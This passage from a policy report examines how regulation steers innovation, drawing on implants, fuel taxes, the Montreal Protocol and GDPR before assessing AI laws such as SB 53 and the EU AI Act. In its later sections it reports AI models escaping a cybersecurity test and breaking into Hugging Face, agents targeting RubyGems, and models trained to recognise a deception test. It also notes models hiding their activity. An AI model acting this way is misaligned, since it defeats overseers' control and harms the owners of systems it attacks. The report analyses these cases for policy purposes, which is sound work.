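Patients might also have become afraid of implants, which would have reduced demand for new ones whatever the suppliers did. To account for this, Galasso and Luo left out jaw and breast implants and compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced much the same patients and the same risk of lawsuits but could more easily buy polymers outside the United States. American implant patents still fell significantly relative to foreign ones. Device approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration showed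 a similar decline, so companies had not merely stopped patenting their inventions. Something else could still explain the decline, but it would need to have affected American implant makers around 1990 without affecting their foreign rivals or the makers of other devices.

In this case the law mostly led to less innovation. Companies do not seem to have switched much of their research from implants to other devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. If companies had only postponed their inventions, we would expect patents to have then risen above the usual level, but they did not. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They did not estimate how many injuries the lawsuits prevented, so we can't tell from their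 figure whether patients were worse off overall.

### Who can make the product safer

Liability does not always reduce invention. Galasso and Luo knew of only two earlier statistical studies of the question, and in both, more liability went with more invention. In the 1980s, large American companies that spent more on liability insurance also spent a larger share of their revenue on research, although that might only mean that risky industries need more of both. In the other study, patents on medical devices fell when American states limited malpractice claims against doctors. Doctors who are less likely to be sued have less reason to pay for devices that prevent injuries.

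*Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) gives examples of inventions that reduce harm, such as syringes with retractable needles and drug containers with safety caps. A company that might have to pay for injuries has a reason to develop products like these.

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of leading device companies, Galasso and Luo found both effects. When patients sued over one category of device, companies launched fewer new products in that category, even if they had not been sued themselves. However, they did not file fewer patents, and the lawsuits seem to have led them to develop safer devices.

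The most important factor is probably whether the company that has to pay can reduce the danger. A syringe maker can redesign its syringes, but DuPont did not design Vitek's jaw joints and had little to lose by leaving the market.

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, because many start-ups may depend on a few large suppliers and would go bankrupt before they could pay a big claim. Like DuPont, a company that sells access to a general AI model has many kinds of customer and could refuse the medical ones. But it can also change how the model behaves, which DuPont could not do with a jaw joint. Liability is therefore more likely to produce a safer model if courts can hold the developer responsible for the faults it can fix, and not for everything its customers do.

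### Making one design more expensive

Some of the best evidence that prices can redirect invention comes from the car industry. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, sorted car patents into "dirty" ones for combustion engines and "clean" ones for technologies such as electric and hybrid cars. Their data cover 80 countries and several decades. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, puts the effect at 8% to 10% more clean patents when fuel prices rise by 10%.

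Drivers pay the same whether a tax or an oil shortage has raised the price of fuel, so this is good evidence that a fuel tax would influence carmakers. They might respond less if they expected the next government to repeal the tax.

Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence. Companies that had produced dirty inventions tended to produce more of them, and companies were more likely to work on whatever the inventors around them were already developing. An early tax should therefore achieve more than the same tax introduced later, because each clean invention makes further ones more likely. This supports Turner's argument for acting soon, at least in industries where expertise builds up over many years.

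The European carbon market, which opened in 2005, works in a similar way. Power stations and factories must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so cleaner equipment saves them money. Sites had to take part if they met criteria such as a minimum capacity. A company with a plant just above the limit could therefore be very similar to one with a plant just below it, but only the first needed permits.

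*Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used these criteria and found that the market increased low-carbon patents by up to 10% among the companies it covered. Those companies' patents for other technologies did not fall, so low-carbon research had not displaced their other research. The market had no effect on companies outside it, so low-carbon invention in Europe as a whole rose by less than 10%.

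### Targets that no current product meets

A company can pay a tax and carry on as before, but legislators sometimes remove that option by setting a standard that no existing product can meet. In 1970 the US Congress told carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years, and most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. It is hard to measure how much of this invention the law caused, because it applied to every new car sold in the country and left no similar group for comparison.

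The Montreal Protocol is easier to study. In this 1987 treaty, high-income countries agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and many other products. According to a common account, the treaty changed little because industry already had substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives.

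Dugoua tested this account with 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned them, and compared these counts with those for other chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Hardly any patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987. After the treaty, the number rose by 400%. A second method, which weights the other chemicals to make a closer comparison, gives a rise of 135%. These estimates differ so much that the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

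Patents on substitutes rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty made them valuable. The increase was about as large for substitutes that did not go into consumer appliances, so pressure from shoppers probably did not cause it. Chemists had known about the molecules in theory for decades, but they still had to test their toxicity and get them to work in real equipment.

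An earlier American rule, which banned CFCs in spray cans by 1978, had no such effect. Manufacturers switched to pumps and other cheap alternatives that already existed, and the number of patents on the 14 substitutes barely changed. A ban is unlikely to produce much invention if companies can comply by using something they already have.

The treaty also made it hard to escape the rules by moving production. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and threatened to ban products made with CFCs. The first target was a modest 50% cut by 1998. As research made further cuts cheaper, governments agreed in 1990 and 1992 to ban CFCs completely. Dugoua argues that a modest agreement can lead to stronger ones in this way, provided it is binding.

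This somewhat supports Amodei's plan to start with light AI laws and tighten them later. But a transparency law does not force companies to invent anything, and the ozone negotiators had five years to tighten their treaty. They also knew exactly which chemicals they wanted to get rid of.

Even so, some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to phase those down as well. The treaty had moved industry away from a harm its negotiators knew about and towards one they had not tried to prevent.

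### Opening and closing markets

Governments can also encourage invention by increasing the number of buyers. Galasso and Luo describe a study by the economist Amy Finkelstein of three policy changes meant to get more people to use existing vaccines. After these changes, clinical trials of new vaccines became two and a half times as common, although none of the policies paid for new vaccines directly.

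Another study they describe found that the introduction of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, had no such effect on drugs. A policy has to change what people buy to affect what companies invent, and older people did not take more medicines after Medicare began. Drug companies therefore gained no larger market, and the number of new drugs for diseases of old age did not rise.

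The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems to have closed part of the market for phone apps. Since May 2018, developers have had to ask people's permission before using their data for things like targeted advertising. This made it harder to earn money from a free app by collecting its users' data.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that only half as many new ones appeared in the following quarters. Using a model of the market with and without GDPR, they predict that in the long run it reduces both app use and the benefit people get from apps by about a third. The benefit estimate leaves out the value of better privacy.

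Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps GDPR had removed. The implant study, by contrast, used other medical devices to estimate what would have happened without the lawsuits. If Google had cleared out abandoned apps in the same months, for example, a before-and-after count would have included those removals in GDPR's effect. The same weakness affects the finding that new apps fell by half, though GDPR probably caused some of a drop that large.

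GDPR seems to have changed the apps that remained as well as reducing the number available. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary of the study from the American research organisation that published it, reports that GDPR made European apps less intrusive. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much people value their privacy and how good the missing apps would have been, neither of which the study could measure.

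### The state as a customer

Some of the best statistical evidence about how governments influence AI comes from government purchases of software, though these are not regulation in the usual sense. Chinese police forces hire private companies to run facial recognition systems. Those companies get access to surveillance video, which they can use to train software for other customers. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) examined whether this access led the companies to develop more commercial products, such as systems that recognise shoppers.

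Companies that win police contracts may be better than those that don't, or have better political connections. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared winners whose contracts were in areas with many high-resolution cameras per person to winners whose contracts were in areas with few. A contract brings money and connections in either area, but it brings far more video where there are more cameras.

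Over three years, companies with contracts in heavily monitored areas released about two more commercial products than companies with contracts in less monitored areas. The two groups had followed similar paths before they won the contracts, so a difference in quality is unlikely to explain the result. The first group also released more software for the government, so police work did not displace commercial work. The count is rough because the program that sorted the products by customer was right only about 72% of the time.

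*AI-tocracy*, a companion study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest led Chinese governments to buy more facial recognition, and argues that this demand stimulated further innovation. These studies support the steering claim, but they offer little comfort to people who want safer AI, because a government can steer technology toward watching its citizens as effectively as toward protecting them.

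### Less, different or elsewhere

A rule can reduce innovation without being aimed at any technology. French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share with a patent dropped suddenly just below 50 employees. Firms about to reach the threshold seemed to avoid inventions that would make them grow.

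Small firms can differ in many ways, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. For example, a firm that already sold car parts to China would gain from a boom in Chinese car sales. Patents usually increased when a firm's market grew, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimate that the extra duties reduce innovation in France by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They did not measure what workers gain from the duties.

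Even this general burden changed the kind of innovation. Only small improvements declined, perhaps because a firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway wanted an invention big enough to justify the cost. Inventions also shifted towards labour-saving automation. A law written to protect workers therefore gave firms a reason to replace them, an effect that would have been hard to predict from its text. An earlier comparison of multinational companies' research in different countries found the opposite pattern, in which employment protection reduced radical inventions but not small improvements. It would therefore be unwise to assume that regulation doesn't affect major inventions.

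The studies suggest that rules are most likely to redirect innovation when they target a product feature and companies have a realistic chance of inventing an alternative, as with fuel prices and the Montreal Protocol. Rules are more likely to reduce innovation when they make it expensive for companies to grow, or when they put the risk on a supplier that would rather leave the market than redesign its product. GDPR had both effects, since some developers changed their apps and others gave up.

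The evidence that regulation moves innovation to other countries is weaker than politicians' speeches suggest. Whether a rule has this effect often depends mainly on what it applies to. GDPR covers apps used in Europe, so a developer who sells to Europeans can't avoid it by moving from Paris to California. French labour rules cover workers in France, so a company can avoid them by hiring elsewhere. Innovation can also shift abroad without any company moving, as when American implant makers lost their suppliers and fell behind foreign rivals.

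In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) looked for such losses in 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They found no absolute fall in European innovation after GDPR, the EU's climate programme or its AI Act. In green technology and AI, Europe did better than the United States. Privacy patents fell relative to those in other countries, but the number of high-quality ones rose. More AI inventors also moved from the United States to Europe than the reverse, contrary to the common claim that regulation drives them away.

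These findings are useful evidence against the claim that European innovation has collapsed, but weaker evidence about the effects of the AI Act. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after receiving them. The Act became law in August 2024 and the patent data came out in February 2026, so hardly any of the patents could reflect the law in operation. Tomić and Dragičević mostly measured what happened after the EU proposed the Act in 2021, when companies in many countries were investing heavily in AI.

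They also argue that regulation redirects innovation when governments provide funding alongside it. The climate programme came with a €1 trillion investment plan, and the EU passed a €43 billion programme for computer chips alongside the AI Act, but GDPR had no comparable funding. This pattern fits their argument, but we can't tell from only three cases how much the rules added to what the subsidies would have achieved alone.

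### How much of this applies to AI

Reviews of this research do not offer a general rule for AI. *Regulation and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, 2025) concludes that the effect depends on the type of rule, the size of the company and the industry. It also points out that most studies look at established industries and at one kind of rule at a time. *Mapping the relationship between regulation and innovation from an interdisciplinary perspective* (Cunha and Donadelli, 2025) notes that governments' renewed interest in industrial policy has increased the demand for better evidence. The existing studies are least informative about cases like AI, a new industry in which several governments are adding rules and subsidies at once.

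Another difficulty is that only a small number of developers build frontier models, whereas the French study could average over more than 180,000 firms. Their reactions to a new law may depend on a few executives and investors, and an average from another industry won't predict these reactions well. A law that covered every frontier developer would also leave no similar group for comparison. But officials who deal with ten companies can find out what each has changed, which they couldn't do with millions of apps.

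The French result suggests that a developer just below the $500 million revenue threshold in California's frontier-model law might delay a product to avoid the heavier duties. This would probably matter less than it did in France, because an AI company growing severalfold each year would soon cross the threshold anyway.

Speed is a bigger problem for the steering claim. Patents on CFC substitutes took about two years to show a clear increase, and implants took four to five years to recover after Congress protected the suppliers. Frontier developers may release several generations of models in that time. A company can make some changes to an AI system within days, such as adding a warning or blocking a type of request. But redirecting research towards a different kind of model is likely to take much longer, and by then the existing kind may already be widely used.

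An AI company can move more easily than a chemical manufacturer in some ways, because it can train a model in one country and offer it over the internet in another. A government can still regulate which models companies sell in its country if it can block those that don't comply. Laws on how companies train models are easier to escape, unless the countries with enough chips and electricity have similar rules. The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol were designed for this sort of problem. Moving is still slow and expensive for developers, because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and take years to build.

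Patents are also a poor measure of progress in software. AI companies keep many of their methods secret and publish others in papers without patenting them. Even in medicine, lawsuits reduced the number of new products but not the number of patents, so a study that counted only patents would have missed the effect. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* recommends combining several measures because no single one is complete. Beraja and colleagues counted software releases, and Janßen and colleagues counted apps, but neither count measures the quality of the products. For AI safety, it would be more useful to know how much of their staff and computing power developers devote to it, and how that changes after a new law, but companies rarely publish those figures.

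The most important difference may be what officials can measure. Fuel taxes and carbon permits worked because litres of petrol and tonnes of carbon dioxide can be counted, so a company could lower its bill only by using less petrol or emitting less carbon dioxide. Regulators can also measure some present harms from AI, such as the number of injured patients or the money people lose to fraud. But nobody can reliably measure whether a model would turn against its operators.

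Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah distinguish innovation that helps a company comply with a rule from innovation that helps it get around the rule. They cite earlier work suggesting that narrow rules are more likely to produce the second kind. A law requiring every frontier model to pass one particular test for deception would be very narrow. Developers would have a strong reason to build models that pass, and the easiest way might be to train a model to recognise the test.

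## What AI laws have changed in how AI is built

AI developers have changed some of their products after a regulator stepped in. These cases test the claim that regulation steers technology more directly than patents on car engines do, but there are few of them, and companies rarely reveal what they would have done otherwise. The law is most likely to have caused a change that came soon after an order, cost the company money and went no further than the order required. The stage of work that changed also matters, since a rule can affect what data a developer collects, how it trains and tests a model, when it releases the model, or only who may use it.

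### Orders that took a product away

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. California's ban didn't apply in other states, so Waymo might have paused freeway rides even without it, but the company can no longer decide by itself when to resume them in California.

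Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. Driverless-car recalls usually lead to new software, so the cars' design may change too, though perhaps not because of the freeway ban. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, the ban will cause some injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers.

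California can take driverless cars off the road because companies need a state permit to run them. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. It cited cost and competition, and Cruise had been losing a lot of money before the suspension, so the suspension was not the only cause. Still, this is one of the few cases where enforcement probably helped end a research programme.

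Weyl, Evans and White report in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that in mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which of them were American. It probably wouldn't have withdrawn its best products so suddenly without the order.

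Weyl and colleagues mention the episode only briefly and don't name the law behind it. The restriction looks like an export control because it was based on nationality and covered the company's own staff. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. If that was the legal basis, export controls, which the government has used for decades on things like weapons technology and computer chips, reached a frontier model faster than any AI law has. The order changed who could use the models but doesn't seem to have changed how Anthropic builds them. By November the company had released successors to both, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

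### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on so much of this data, had not properly informed people, and did not check whether users were children. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. By then it had made several changes:

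- it asked users in Italy to confirm that they were old enough
- it gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their personal data in training
- it let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training by switching off their chat history.

OpenAI asked about age only in Italy, where the regulator had demanded it, so the order almost certainly caused this change. It probably led to the form too, since OpenAI offered the form to the people European privacy law protects. OpenAI might have introduced the history setting anyway, because businesses were already worried about employees pasting secrets into ChatGPT.

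The order affected the release of ChatGPT and the data for later models, but it hardly changed the model Italians had been using before the ban. OpenAI had already trained that model on huge amounts of text from the web, and did not retrain it without the data of people who objected. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company appealed.

European privacy law also delayed training at Meta. In June 2024 the company postponed its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, at the request of Ireland's regulator. About a year later, after telling people about the plan and giving them a way to opt out, it trained on the posts of everyone who had not objected.

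### Changes to the product itself

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to keep sexual material away from minors.

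Some companies had gone further before the law took effect. In October 2025 Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month. OpenAI had introduced parental controls in September, and it then added a system that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT and applies stricter settings to apparent minors. These measures changed the products' design and required engineering work, such as building and testing the age estimator.

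SB 243 can't have been the only reason, because it did not require either step. Parents had sued both companies over their children's deaths. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and senators had proposed banning them for minors nationwide. Bad publicity must have mattered too. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators when it announced its decision, which lost it part of its audience. The companies would probably have done less, or acted later, if nobody had been able to sue or investigate them. The case supports the steering claim, although it shows little about the effect of any single law.

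The evidence is weaker for the EU's labelling rules. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are not human, and developers have had to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated images, sound, video and text. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks, Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. More than 180 organisations signed a code of practice on labelling, including OpenAI, which uses both a signed record of a file's origin and an invisible watermark, and has extended these to audio. But OpenAI was already attaching such records to images in early 2024, so the law probably led it to extend a practice it had adopted voluntarily.

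The FTC's newer inquiry could have more effect on how developers build their models. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026), but it has not announced any design changes because of the inquiry.

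In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. A similar order against a frontier developer would destroy something worth far more. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices in general, so it could also pursue a developer for breaking a promise in its published safety policy. This gives the wording of those policies some legal weight even in states without an AI law.

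### Safety policies before and after the disclosure laws

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A company can sign a code of practice to show how it complies. The EU has since postponed other parts of the Act. According to Gao, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2028. The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

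California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the frameworks must also cover models that developers use only internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

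*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the best study of how developers have responded, traces 710 commitments through successive versions of twelve developers' public safety policies. When developers changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document in 75% of cases. That share falls to just under half if new commitments are also counted as changes.

The table adds up Zhu's figures separately for the six revisions before SB 53 took effect and the six after.

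| | Before January 1, 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved | 113 | 117 |
| Commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |
| Changes that the developer's own account did not clearly identify | 60% | 67% |

The number of new commitments more than doubled to 121, but Meta added 57 of them in one revision. Without Meta, the number rose from 52 to 64, which could easily be chance. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, so signing did not cause its new commitments. SB 53 may have contributed to them, or Meta may have wanted to catch up with competitors whose policies were already longer.

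SB 53 could also have made policies weaker, because a company that is legally bound by its promises has a reason to promise less. Anthropic, for example, loosened its unilateral commitments in a major revision in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. Zhu's figures don't show this effect across developers, since the share of changed commitments that were weakened fell slightly, from 78% to 72%, but there were too few revisions to rule it out. Developers also knew months in advance what SB 53 would require, and the EU's duties had started in August 2025, so some revisions in the "before" column may already reflect the laws.

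The last row of the table covers silent changes. Zhu counted a change as silent if someone who read only the developer's explanation would not learn that the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Developers were silent about 70% of the commitments they weakened, compared with 52% of those they strengthened. Under a more lenient definition, which accepts a vague mention of the subject, only 30% of all changes over the whole period were silent.

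Some of the unannounced changes matter a great deal. Google DeepMind's policy had set a danger threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the earlier rate. The next version dropped the number, but the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. In the next version of its policy, OpenAI wrote only that it may do so, and it left this change out of its list of changes.

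Zhu used Anthropic's models for much of the sorting, and no second person checked it independently, which is an awkward way to judge Anthropic's own policy. The models did usually agree with one another about whether a commitment had become weaker, but they agreed less about whether a developer had announced the change.

Both laws allow vague explanations. SB 53 requires a reason for a revision, and the EU's code requires a description of how and why the policy changed, but neither requires a list of every commitment that changed. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with five of its seven revisions, which shows that such a list is easy to produce. It did not publish a marked-up copy with its largest revision, in which Zhu found 58 unannounced changes.

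### Did the laws only write down what companies already did?

Critics can point to SB 53 itself, in which the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks "an industry best practice" (reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026, a collection of safety rules and examples). Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, and many other developers followed after a 2024 summit in Seoul. On July 31, 2026, two days before the EU could start imposing fines, OpenAI explained how its safety work fitted the EU's code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A company that can comply by describing its existing work has little reason to do anything new, like the spray-can makers who already had pumps when the United States banned CFCs.

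This objection is mostly right about the leading companies' publication of safety policies, but less convincing about companies that lagged behind. According to the same finding in SB 53, not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Companies can also drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. Under SB 53, a large developer must keep a safety policy, though it can still weaken it.

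The laws have also added some duties that were not normal practice. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's law and the EU's code require similar reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that models used internally have had little outside oversight, although companies increasingly use them to automate AI research.

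The EU's code also requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the people given these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could change which safety research a company does, since someone now has a claim on its computing power for that work. But the document is about how companies should interpret the code, and there are no public figures on whether any of them has given its safety staff more computing power as a result.

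According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, state laws could have effects beyond state borders, because many developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live. So far, that standard mostly requires disclosure. AEI calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) similarly see SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need. On that view, the law can be useful even if it changed little about how companies built their models in its first year, as long as officials learn from what companies send them.

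### The first test of incident reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which news reports described as a model going rogue. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law, SB 53, did not cover the incident. SB 53's definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The hypothetical reporting duty had a similar gap because it did not cover near misses. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's outlet that narrowing the original bill had been a mistake.

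OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as wanting the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. The existing law probably made this easier, as people who accept the preparation claim would expect, but it took a real break-in to get the state to act.

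The EU's rules worked better, though not reliably. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that the company had not reported a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software library. Independent security researchers had made that incident public. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit a security flaw. The company also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

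The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious" incidents, but it isn't clear how serious they have to be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A developer that interprets "serious" narrowly can choose not to report the near misses that would give the earliest warning.

Within days of the RubyGems revelation, OpenAI disclosed further cases of models acting unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The researchers and the press probably deserve most of the credit for this change in how the company monitors its models, because the announcement followed their revelations so closely. The law helped by giving the Commission grounds to ask why it had received no report. The Commission had also warned the industry about reporting earlier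 that month.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, adds that the Office also asked the two companies about their agents' break-ins, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. In November the Commission asked for more details, including how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the Commission publishes the answers, they could show better than any published policy whether the Act has changed how developers test their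 models.

### What governments could use in an emergency

To be useful against a catastrophic threat, an authority would need staff who understand AI models, access to those models, early reports of trouble and the power to stop a company. No authority has all of these yet.

| Authority | Access to the technology | Incident reports | Power to stop a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and test models | Serious incidents, loosely defined | Yes, but not yet used |
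| California, frontier models | Summaries that developers write | Mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophes | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Documents that developers write | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | No |
| California, driverless cars | Data from companies | Crashes | Yes, used in 2023 and 2026 |
| FTC | Documents and testimony | Only through its inquiries | Through a settlement or a court |
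| US government, 2026 order | Not public | Not public | Yes, obeyed within hours |

The EU's powers are the broadest. The AI Office can have a model withdrawn from the European market, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is a very small amount for a company of that size.

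But the Office has few people for this work. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that the first questions went to more than 30 developers, or about one per staff member. An open letter summarised by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) adds that developers still partly decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. An inspector with full access could confirm that a company had met its own standard without knowing whether that standard was adequate.

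California depends even more on what companies tell it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state's attorney general has to rely on journalists and whistleblowers. Late amendments also narrowed the law's protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

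The laws have at least begun to create jobs for people who know the subject. One *Trust but Verify* author has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. But another has joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers now works at OpenAI. An agency that trains experts may lose many of them to the companies it oversees, which can pay far more.

The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best evidence that a government could stop a frontier model quickly. Anthropic obeyed within hours, at great cost to itself, and the government did not first need an AI law or a court judgment against the company. But the order cut off customers and foreign staff, and a model that had started to act against its developer would be just as dangerous with no customers. To stop such a model, the government would need to know that something was wrong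 and also stop the model from running inside the company.

The gap is widest for models that are still in development. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they are put on the market. Huxiu argues that many of the Act's duties may therefore not have applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. If the narrow reading is right, the AI Office could withdraw a chatbot used by millions, but might have to wait for a more dangerous model to go on sale before acting. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Such a team might notice weeks before outsiders that a model was hiding its activity, but it would still need the legal power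 to make the company stop working on the model.

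## Whether routine institutions prepared societies for disasters in other fields

No authority has yet had to deal with an AI catastrophe, so the claim that routine institutions prepare societies for disasters has to be tested on other dangers. Pandemics, nuclear accidents and the loss of the ozone layer are useful cases because governments already had agencies, laws or treaties when these problems arose. The strongest evidence for the claim would be an institution built for everyday work, such as paying doctors, that also helped in a disaster. An agency that a government set up after a smaller disaster of the same kind would be weaker evidence.

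### Pandemic scores and Covid-19 deaths

In late 2019, just before Covid-19 appeared, two American organisations and the research arm of the *Economist*'s publisher released the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

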